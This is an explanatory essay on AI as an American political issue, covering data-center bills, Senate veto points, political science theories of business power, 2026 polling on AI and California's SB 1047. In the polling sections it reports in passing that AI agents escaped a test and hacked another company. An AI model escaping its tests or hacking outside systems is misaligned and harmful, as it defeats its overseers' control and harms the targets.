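# Can voters and legislators restrain frontier AI companies? The record of AI as a political issue

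## How voters and legislators can reach an AI company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Within existing law, each decides which models to train, when to release them and how much to tell the public about them. Voters and legislators can try to change those decisions through elections, statutes, building permits, ballot measures and bad publicity.

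AI became an election issue in the United States in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's outlook, cites an exit poll from the November midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers (the buildings that house the computers AI models run on) a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. A lot has to happen before that kind of voter interest changes a company's decisions.

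### From opinion to conduct

Six things must happen for voters to change what an AI company does. People hold a view, that view affects how they vote, and candidates notice. A bill then gets past every veto point, meaning any person or body that can block it alone. Finally, a regulator enforces the law, and the company changes what it does. The second step depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, not which side they take on it.

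The Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026, a modest bill, shows how each step between voters and an AI company can fail. The bill dealt with who pays for the new power lines and power plants that data centers need.

About six in ten Americans supported limiting the number of new data centers, as the Associated Press reported in *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026), and a majority worried about electricity prices or water. But people can worry about their electricity bills without having a view on how a utility should divide the cost of a substation, and legislators can easily satisfy such a general worry with a vague law.

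The worry also has to affect how people vote, and party loyalty or the price of groceries can outweigh it. In Ohio it looked strong enough to matter. The bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Jon Husted, was in a tight race, and his party's Senate campaign arm called the issue the "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

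The candidates noticed, but the attention that put the bill on the calendar also gave each party a reason to prefer fighting over the bill to passing it. Republicans wanted Democrats on the record before the election. Democrats thought the bill too weak and knew that passing it could help Husted keep his seat.

The House passed the bill 417 to 3. In the Senate it got 57 votes to 43 and failed, because it needed 60.

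The bill would not have achieved much even if the president had signed it. It required state utility regulators only to consider a standard that charges large power customers for the upgrades they need, and a regulator could have considered the standard and declined to adopt it. Even where a regulator adopted it, a rich company could have paid the charge and built the same data center.

Seven weeks later, after the midterms but before any new senator took office, the Senate passed a broader bill 62 to 33. It would make data centers pay for the energy they use (Associated Press, *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews*, 2026). The bill paired this tougher wording on costs with faster approval of power plants and transmission lines, which energy developers wanted. The House had not yet acted.

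### What counts as restraint

Restraint here means a change in what a company builds, releases or discloses that it would not have made without outside pressure. The cases in the later sections go on a scale of four levels, according to the legal force of what the pressure produced:

1. A voluntary pledge.
2. A legal duty to disclose, for instance to publish a safety plan or to file an incident report (a notice to a public authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm).
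3. A legal duty to be audited or tested by outsiders.
4. A public power to delay or stop.

No statute uses this scale, which ranks measures by their legal force rather than their effect. A pledge that requires a company to spend heavily can change more than a disclosure duty it can meet at little expense. A town that refuses a permit for a data center uses a level 4 power, but only over one site, and the company may build in the next county.

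Under the definition, a change also counts as restraint only if the company would not have made it anyway. A statute that codifies existing company practice formally counts as level 2 but restrains nobody, at least until a company wants to stop. Relevant evidence includes whether the company announced the change before the pressure began, whether it lobbied against the rule, and whether rivals who faced no such pressure did the same thing. The company's own explanation counts for less, because companies have an interest in how their actions are seen. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell frontier models, gain from rules that burden competitors more than themselves, and benefit from a reputation for caution.

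The test is harder to apply because a company may change course to head off a law that then never passes. That would still be restraint, but it would leave very little evidence.

### The American machinery

A bill in Congress normally goes first to a committee, whose chair can block it by never scheduling a vote. Chairs also protect their committees' jurisdiction, and after the midterms some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI for that reason, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

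A minority of senators can filibuster a bill by refusing to let debate end. Sixteen senators can file a motion to end debate, but passing it takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* adds that most bills can be filibustered at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The only quick way around this is unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Husted had tried to get it earlier in September and failed.

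The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Governors have a similar power over state bills. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives in the Congress that sits from January 2027. Democrats therefore need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If every member votes, overriding President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

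States can pass their own laws, but a valid federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Floor preemption, the milder form, overrides state laws weaker than the federal one but leaves stricter ones in force. A moratorium is a temporary ban, and in AI politics the word refers to two unrelated bans, one on enforcing state AI laws and one on building data centers. An executive order is weaker than a statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some federal money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

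Some states also let voters pass laws directly, which bypasses several veto points at once. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives an example in Matt Grossmann's podcast interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, gathered signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, the measure looked certain to win. The legislature passed its own privacy law in 2018 because legislators can later amend laws they pass themselves. When companies tried to weaken that law, Mactaggart won a second ballot measure in 2020, which later amendments may only strengthen. Culpepper says Amazon then wrote a much milder bill for Virginia, as part of an effort to keep California's version from becoming the national standard.

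A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure. This spending can have the most effect in a primary, the election that chooses a party's candidate, because far fewer people vote than in a general election. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively decides who takes the seat.

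### Quiet politics and loud politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on hostile takeovers, which most voters never think about, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He compared them with the politics of executive pay, which draws much more public attention. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

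In the Dutch example of quiet politics, managers dominated a committee on takeover rules, and the outcome served their first priority, keeping their defences against takeovers. The review *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that Culpepper read the committee as proof that managers could set the agenda, even though it could look like a failure. In his account, managers relied on skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, and campaign donations mattered little.

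In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" where technology executives briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the resulting report emphasized funding and had little on safeguards. Both had objected to the format at the time, and they partly blame it for the failure of later bills. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, it's hard to say which mattered more.

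Business can win even when politics is loud. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes Swiss referendums in which united business groups lost on immigration and executive pay but defeated an inheritance tax after persuading the public it would kill small firms. He also notes that companies now act more on their own than through associations, which lets governments play them off against one another, as Britain did with its large banks after the financial crisis.

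Applied to AI, the theory predicts that companies will lose influence over things voters can see, such as a nearby data center, and keep their advantage on legal details such as which models a law covers, what counts as an incident, and who picks the auditor. It also suggests that heavy election spending by AI companies is a sign that the quieter methods have stopped working.

Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee argue that scandal makes voters pay attention to an issue they had ignored. Their surveys of nearly 70,000 people in six countries included experiments in which reading a real news story about a corporate scandal raised support for regulation. Their best example is from 2010, when Senate hearings exposed emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged a product they were selling to clients. Republican opposition to the Dodd-Frank financial reform crumbled within days. The collapse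 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX produced no such demand for rules, because conservative media blamed one dishonest man while liberal media blamed a lack of regulation.

Culpepper told Grossmann that an AI failure or a crash in AI investment would bring "big AI regulation". That is a bold forecast to base on hand-picked cases, and Lee conceded in the same conversation that the average effect across all scandals might be small.

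### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson instead considered whether a rule's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) sets out the four resulting types. If both are spread widely, the politics is majoritarian. If both are narrow, organized groups fight each other. Narrow benefits with widely spread costs produce "client politics", where the beneficiaries usually get their way because nobody else is following the issue. Wilson called the politics entrepreneurial when costs are narrow and benefits are widely spread, because someone has to mobilize a public that will not organize itself.

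Clean air is the textbook example of that last type. As the political scientist Melnick puts it, each citizen gains a little and a small number of companies pay a lot. AI safety rules divide benefits and costs in the same way, with even fewer companies paying. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter built on Wilson's scheme, points out that future victims of gun violence can't organize because they don't yet know who they are. Future victims of an AI accident can't organize for the same reason. The chapter notes that about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favored stronger background checks at gun shows, yet Congress defeated the proposal several times. It allows that politicians may act for the unorganized public if they expect it to get angry and vote on the issue.

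Wilson's scheme therefore predicts that safety bills will be hard to pass and that opponents of data centers will have an easier time, because a data center's burdens fall on particular neighbors who can fill a town meeting. But safety bills are not hopeless, since environmental, safety and consumer regulation grew very rapidly in the fifteen years before DeLong's review, despite organized opposition.

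Wilson's scheme is hard to apply to AI because often nobody knows who will bear its costs and who will benefit, a problem DeLong relays from another reviewer. A voter unsure whether AI will take her job or cure her illness doesn't fit neatly into any of the scheme's four categories.

### How often majorities get their way

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips measured how well state policy follows public opinion. They estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education and health care. Their two main findings were that policy responds strongly to opinion and that it matches the majority only half the time. Both can be true if a typical state adopts a policy only once support reaches, say, 65%.

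Random choice would also match majority opinion half the time. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators did better, voting with majority opinion 66% of the time. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that majorities often lose outside the floor vote, when bills stall in committee, are vetoed or are never scheduled.

The follow-up paper *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirmed the deficit with newer data but found it somewhat smaller on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were also more likely to move toward the majority's position when the majority was large. For AI, this implies that broad agreement will help, but that a popular safety bill still has roughly an even chance of passing in any given state. The chance may be lower in the first few years, because most AI rules start from nothing and any delay leaves the majority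 without the rules it wants.

### Is the pressure a good thing?

The democratic argument for voter attention to AI is that a few companies are making decisions that affect everyone. Culpepper argues that popular sovereignty becomes real only when politicians believe voters care about an issue and inform themselves about it. On this view, people should worry about closed-door forums and see an angry electorate as the remedy.

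The case against voter pressure is that angry voters target the wrong problems. Wilson observed that agencies afraid of scandal write rules for even very unlikely events, and that they fear some failures more than others. A drug regulator fears approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one, even when patients die waiting. An AI regulator could easily do the same, guarding against a repeat of the last scandal without examining less familiar dangers.

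Culpepper accepts part of this. He told Grossmann that rules tend to overshoot after a scandal and that companies then weaken them. Dodd-Frank followed this pattern. A 2018 rollback exempted Silicon Valley Bank from some requirements, and the bank fell into crisis in 2023. Mactaggart's answer in California was a law that amendments can only tighten, which protects its rules from lobbyists but also makes bad ones very hard to fix.

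## What the public thinks about AI and how much it affects votes

Pollsters measure concern by asking how people feel about AI, and support for rules by asking what the government should do about it. They measure salience by asking how much AI matters compared with other issues.

In the autumn of 2026, about 80% of Americans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about 1% named technology as the most important problem facing the country. Advocates of regulation can truthfully cite the first figure and opponents the second.

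### Concern about AI

Most Americans were wary of AI well before 2026. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Pollsters with no stake in the matter have since found similar views. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of its 3,488 respondents were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The figures a year earlier were 50% and 10%, a difference small enough to be sampling noise.

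Views on the speed of AI barely moved during 2026 either. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, published results for a similar question in October. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. The pollsters offered slightly different answer options, which could hide a small shift in opinion but not a large one.

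Some measures of concern about AI have risen. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. In December 2025, 63% of the 1,001 registered voters in a Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier.

Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 adults over the four days ending September 20, 2026, after a summer of bad news about AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact, up from 36% in August, but a 3-point rise could easily be chance with a sample of that size.

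People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it than people who don't use it, but they still lean negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March what effect AI would have on the country. Among heavy users, 34% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one, compared with 46% and 11% of non-users. Adults under 30 were the most negative age group, with 53% expecting a negative effect.

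Many of these opinions may rest on little knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

### Support for rules

Americans also wanted more regulation before the accidents of 2026. In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that they thought, by 69% to 15%, that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The following spring the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount", and 65% said too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

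In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

The highest figures come from questions about goals that hardly anyone opposes. In the October AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. People can agree on human control and still oppose every bill on the subject, as the head of an AI company might.

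A Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in late September asked about something closer to a real rule. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 91% considered AI guardrails important and that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The second result is better evidence than a question about guardrails alone because it mentions a drawback, but slower development is not much of a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Legislators would also have to decide who writes the standards, which companies they cover and what happens to a company that fails them, and answers to a broad question about standards don't show what the public wants on any of these points.

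In a Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters favored careful development of AI over racing ahead of countries like China, but they disagreed about who should oversee it. The tech industry itself was the most common choice at 28%, which is odd given how many voters wanted caution. Another 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The poll therefore showed no clear public preference on the question that divided Congress, whether states or the federal government should make the rules.

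Competition with China could also weaken the support. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose in September, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and 23% said to stay ahead of the rest of the world. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults the same week for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most wanted restrictions and a slower pace, but most also thought the US had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development altogether.

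It is hard to slow AI development and stay ahead of China unless China slows down too. People can want both until a campaign makes them choose, and a company fighting a safety bill will talk about China, much as Swiss business groups talked about small firms when they defeated the inheritance tax. The Reuters/Ipsos poll made respondents choose, and the result suggests that safety would win that argument, but no one was spending money on the other side.

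### What people are worried about

Voters who worry about AI may be thinking of job losses, children's use of chatbots or human extinction. Only some of these worries concern frontier safety, meaning the dangers of the most capable models, such as their use in serious attacks or the loss of human control over them.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results of an October 2026 poll of adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In the poll, 73% said there was a "high risk" that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that it would cause people to lose the ability to make their own decisions, 54% that it would increase inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction.

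That list left out children and electricity. Narrative Strategies, a public affairs firm, gave 1,033 registered voters a different list and let them choose more than one concern. Misinformation, scams and fake content came first at 59%, followed by privacy at 50% and jobs at 48%. Unsafe use by children and teenagers tied with humans losing control of powerful AI at 46%. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% of 4,446 adults were concerned about how much electricity AI needs, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). That question was about the amount of electricity, whereas politicians now mostly talk about household bills.

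| Worry | Share | What the share means | Frontier safety? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure systems | 73% | Adults who see a high risk | Yes | The Pulse of NH |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | Adults who see a high risk | No | The Pulse of NH |
| AI's use of electricity | 61% | Adults who are concerned | No | Newsmax |
| Children using AI unsafely | 46% | Registered voters who picked it from a list | Mostly no | Narrative Strategies |
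| Humans losing control of AI | 46% | Registered voters who picked it from a list | Yes | Narrative Strategies |
| Human extinction | 33% | Adults who see a high risk | Yes | The Pulse of NH |

The rows from different polls can't be ranked against each other, because people more readily call something a concern than a high risk. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, for example, 62% of registered voters said AI "could" get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, while only 33% in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. Many people seem to think extinction is possible but not likely. The Reuters/Ipsos share was roughly the same in August 2025, before the summer when AI agents did get out of control.

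People who don't work in AI therefore worry about frontier safety too, especially if hacking counts as part of it. But legislators can address most of the public's other worries without changing how a company trains or releases its most capable model. If they restricted chatbots for children, paid to retrain workers, and made data centers cover their own power costs, they could truthfully claim to have acted on AI.

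Of the public's worries about AI, politicians hear most directly about jobs, and people fear much more for other workers than for themselves. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. But Gallup's September report, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier.

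The ABC poll had a smaller gap of the same kind, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% calling it bad for them personally. This gap may be one reason why widespread concern about AI has had little effect on votes so far. People who worry about AI but expect to keep their own jobs can still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

Polls differ on which generation worries most about AI's effect on jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Two months later, CBS News (2026) found that most people of all ages expected fewer jobs, but that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this.

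### Why 80% and 1% can both be right

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a prompted question names the issue and asks for a reaction. Gallup (2026) regularly asks the best-known open question in American polling: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* for September 2026, the most common answer to what is the country's most important problem was the government or poor leadership, at 30%. The cost of living followed at 13%, the economy in general at 11% and immigration at 10%. Gallup has no separate category for AI, but "Advancement of computers/technology" got 1%, the same as in August, after being below 1% in May, June and July.

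People can care about AI without naming it when answering Gallup's question, because they usually give one or two answers and leave out concerns that aren't at the very front of their minds. Only 3% named healthcare that month, though political campaigns don't treat it as a fringe issue.

Polls get very different results when people can name more issues. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked adults to name, again in their own words, up to five issues for the government to work on in the coming year. About 4 in 10 mentioned healthcare, according to WTOP News' *These are Americans' biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025).

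Gallup's categories may also hide some worry about AI. If a driver says "jobs" because he expects a self-driving truck to replace him, Gallup probably counts his answer under unemployment, and it may count anger about electricity bills under the cost of living. Unemployment also got only 1% in September, so it can't include many answers like the driver's, but the cost of living category is large enough to include quite a few about electricity bills.

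Prompted questions have the opposite fault, because people are reluctant to call an issue unimportant once a pollster has named it. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would say that a candidate doesn't need a plan, whatever the subject, and the mention of job protection makes them even less likely to say so.

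A question that lists AI with other issues is more useful than one about AI alone, because it prompts respondents about every issue in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on October 8, has the fullest list. In the survey, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy came first at 84% and healthcare third at 68%. AI was almost level with gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%), and slightly ahead of the environment and climate policy (41%).

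AI scored lower but ranked similarly in AP-NORC's survey of 1,119 people on October 8–12. EconoTimes reports that 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war in Iran. Immigration and crime were also lower priorities, according to KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026), so AI was not the only much-discussed issue that respondents ranked below prices and the war.

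In an October Gallup poll of registered voters, 30% called the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, according to EconoTimes. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) gives the full ranking, led by the economy, healthcare and Iran.

These surveys are more consistent than their percentages suggest. AI was a middling issue in the autumn of 2026, well behind the economy and healthcare but close to some issues that have shaped American campaigns for decades. The 56% in the November exit poll also came from a question that named AI, and combined it with data centers, so it doesn't show that AI overtook other issues in the last weeks before the election.

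A middling average can include a minority who care intensely. Guns and abortion have influenced elections for years partly because some people vote on those issues alone, and organizations tell them how each candidate voted. The 44% figure for AI doesn't measure how many people would vote on AI alone.

News coverage alone did not make AI a top issue. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed reports of leading AI companies asking for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. The share naming AI in Gallup's open question stayed at 1% that month, though interviews began on September 1, before some of the most alarming stories appeared. Culpepper's theory that scandals make voters pay attention would predict a larger response to a summer in which AI agents hacked a company. Either the scandal was too technical to hold voters' attention, or voters paid attention but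 still ranked AI below issues such as food prices.

### Both parties worry, and many people trust neither

Concern about AI divides the parties less than most political subjects do. In a YouGov (2026) poll for the Economist at the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. In the Narrative Strategies poll, 50% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats picked loss of control as a concern, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

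By October the parties looked further apart. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Trump had by then opposed a slowdown and called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and some Republicans may have followed him. Or opinion may not have changed, and the two pollsters may have got different results because they used different methods. A single pollster repeating the same question would show whether opinion had changed.

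The parties differ more on how much AI matters. In Pew's survey, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34% of those who backed Republicans. The gap on the environment and climate policy was much wider, at 66% to 15%. AI could still become as partisan as climate change, where concern became part of party identity and Republican politicians had little to gain from acting on it. That had not happened by the midterms. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

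Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, that dissatisfaction had not turned into trust in Democrats.

This makes it hard for voters to apply pressure in a general election. People who want cheaper healthcare or less immigration usually know which party to choose, while people who want outside testing of AI models have to find out what each candidate thinks, and most won't. But politicians have an opportunity to make their name on an issue that isn't identified with either party, and a bill's sponsors can more easily win the last few votes they need from the other party when that party's voters are worried too.

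### Would a candidate's position change votes?

People are not very good at explaining their own votes. A Democrat may sincerely say that AI is very important to her and then vote for the party she has supported for thirty years, as she would have done if AI were not an issue.

Pew asked a more relevant question, how people feel about political leaders who support building data centers near them. Among registered voters, 61% said they disliked this in a leader and 8% liked it. Republican voters also disliked it, by 44% to 14%, though 42% did not care either way. This is strong evidence that a politician gains little by championing a local data center. It is weaker evidence about votes, since people dislike many things about the candidates they choose, and it is not evidence about rules for AI models.

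A survey experiment can better estimate how much a candidate's position on AI affects votes. The usual design is a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two invented candidates whose party, experience and policies vary at random. If candidates who favor strict AI rules win 53% of these contests and otherwise similar candidates who oppose them win 47%, favoring the rules rather than opposing them raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 6 percentage points on average. Because party also varies, researchers can see whether the position ever persuades people to choose the other party's candidate. The result would probably still overstate the effect in a real election, where most voters never learn what a candidate thinks about AI.

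People whose votes are already decided are also overrepresented among those who rate AI as important. Most of those who called AI very important in October planned to vote Democratic, so their concern about AI can't take any more votes from Republicans. It can still affect how they choose between two Democrats in a primary, where party loyalty doesn't help them decide and a few thousand votes may be enough to win.

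## California's SB 1047: a safety bill passed and vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who ran for Congress in 2026, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. Both chambers of California's legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

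### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered large modifications of such models if the extra training cost more than $10 million. Wiener's office said covered models would be substantially more powerful than any at the time, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

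The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, and other disasters of similar gravity. It excluded harm where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

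The bill would have required a company, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The company would have had to publish the plan, though it could have redacted trade secrets. Before release, it would have had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and companies would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

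The attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. Courts could also award damages or issue an injunction ordering a company to do something or stop doing it.

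The published plans and incident reports were level 2 restraints, and the audits were level 3. The bill came close to level 4 because the attorney general could ask a court to block a release, but no official had to approve a model in advance.

Anthropic (2024) pointed out that it, Google and OpenAI had already voluntarily adopted safety plans similar to those in SB 1047. The bill would have required plans from companies that had none, made it illegal to mislead the public about them, and tied a company's liability to the quality of its plan.

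### Who got the bill changed

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. He added the $10 million threshold for modified models after startups and their investors complained, but Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, still opposed the bill.

Anthropic won the biggest changes. In July it told Wiener it would support the bill only if he amended it to minimize "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", as KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) reports. It particularly disliked the state's power to punish companies before any harm had happened and the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that would write detailed guidance.

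In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the division from the bill and moved some of its powers to an existing agency. It also narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, and dropped the threat of perjury charges against developers who wrongly certified a model as safe. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

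Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It had also objected to the short deadline for incident reports, the identity checks on large cloud-computing customers and the breadth of the whistleblower protections, but all three stayed in.

Some coverage exaggerated the concessions. KQED wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. But the final text still allowed injunctions, and Anthropic complained that the attorney general could seek them before any harm had occurred.

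There is little sign that voters wanted the bill weakened. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,000 California voters in early August, and its *Poll* reported that they rejected Anthropic's main proposals. This is weak evidence, because AIPI wanted the stronger bill and hardly any voters can have had a settled opinion on the Frontier Model Division. Still, the episode fits Culpepper's prediction that companies keep their influence over legal details. Wiener, however, told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state had a huge budget deficit.

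### Companies and scientists take sides

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter on August 21. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety plans and the new state board, it objected to California running them, not to how they would work.

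OpenAI would have faced audits and liability under the bill, and it offered no federal equivalent. It listed three bills in Congress that it supported. By OpenAI's description, these would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education, none of which would have required OpenAI to do anything.

The same day, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It agreed with OpenAI that national security was in theory a federal responsibility, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic had its own interests in the bill, which would have burdened it less than rivals because it already had a safety plan and some of them did not. It had also just used its influence to shrink the regulator that would have overseen it.

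Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta said the bill could make California unfavorable for AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, was another prominent critic. The tech trade group NetChoice and its co-signers objected in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them.

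Many opponents worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't supervise what strangers do with its model, so critics expected the threat of liability to end open releases. The final text partly addressed this by requiring a company to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and by making anyone who spent enough on modifying a model responsible for the new version. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaply modified copies, so companies that released powerful models openly, as Meta did, had reason to object.

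Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, opposed it. Elon Musk, who owns the frontier company xAI, said it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it.

### Democrats against a Democratic bill

Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill, because developers had no standard test for whether a model might cause a critical harm. She also thought the bill focused on hypothetical disasters and neglected proven problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

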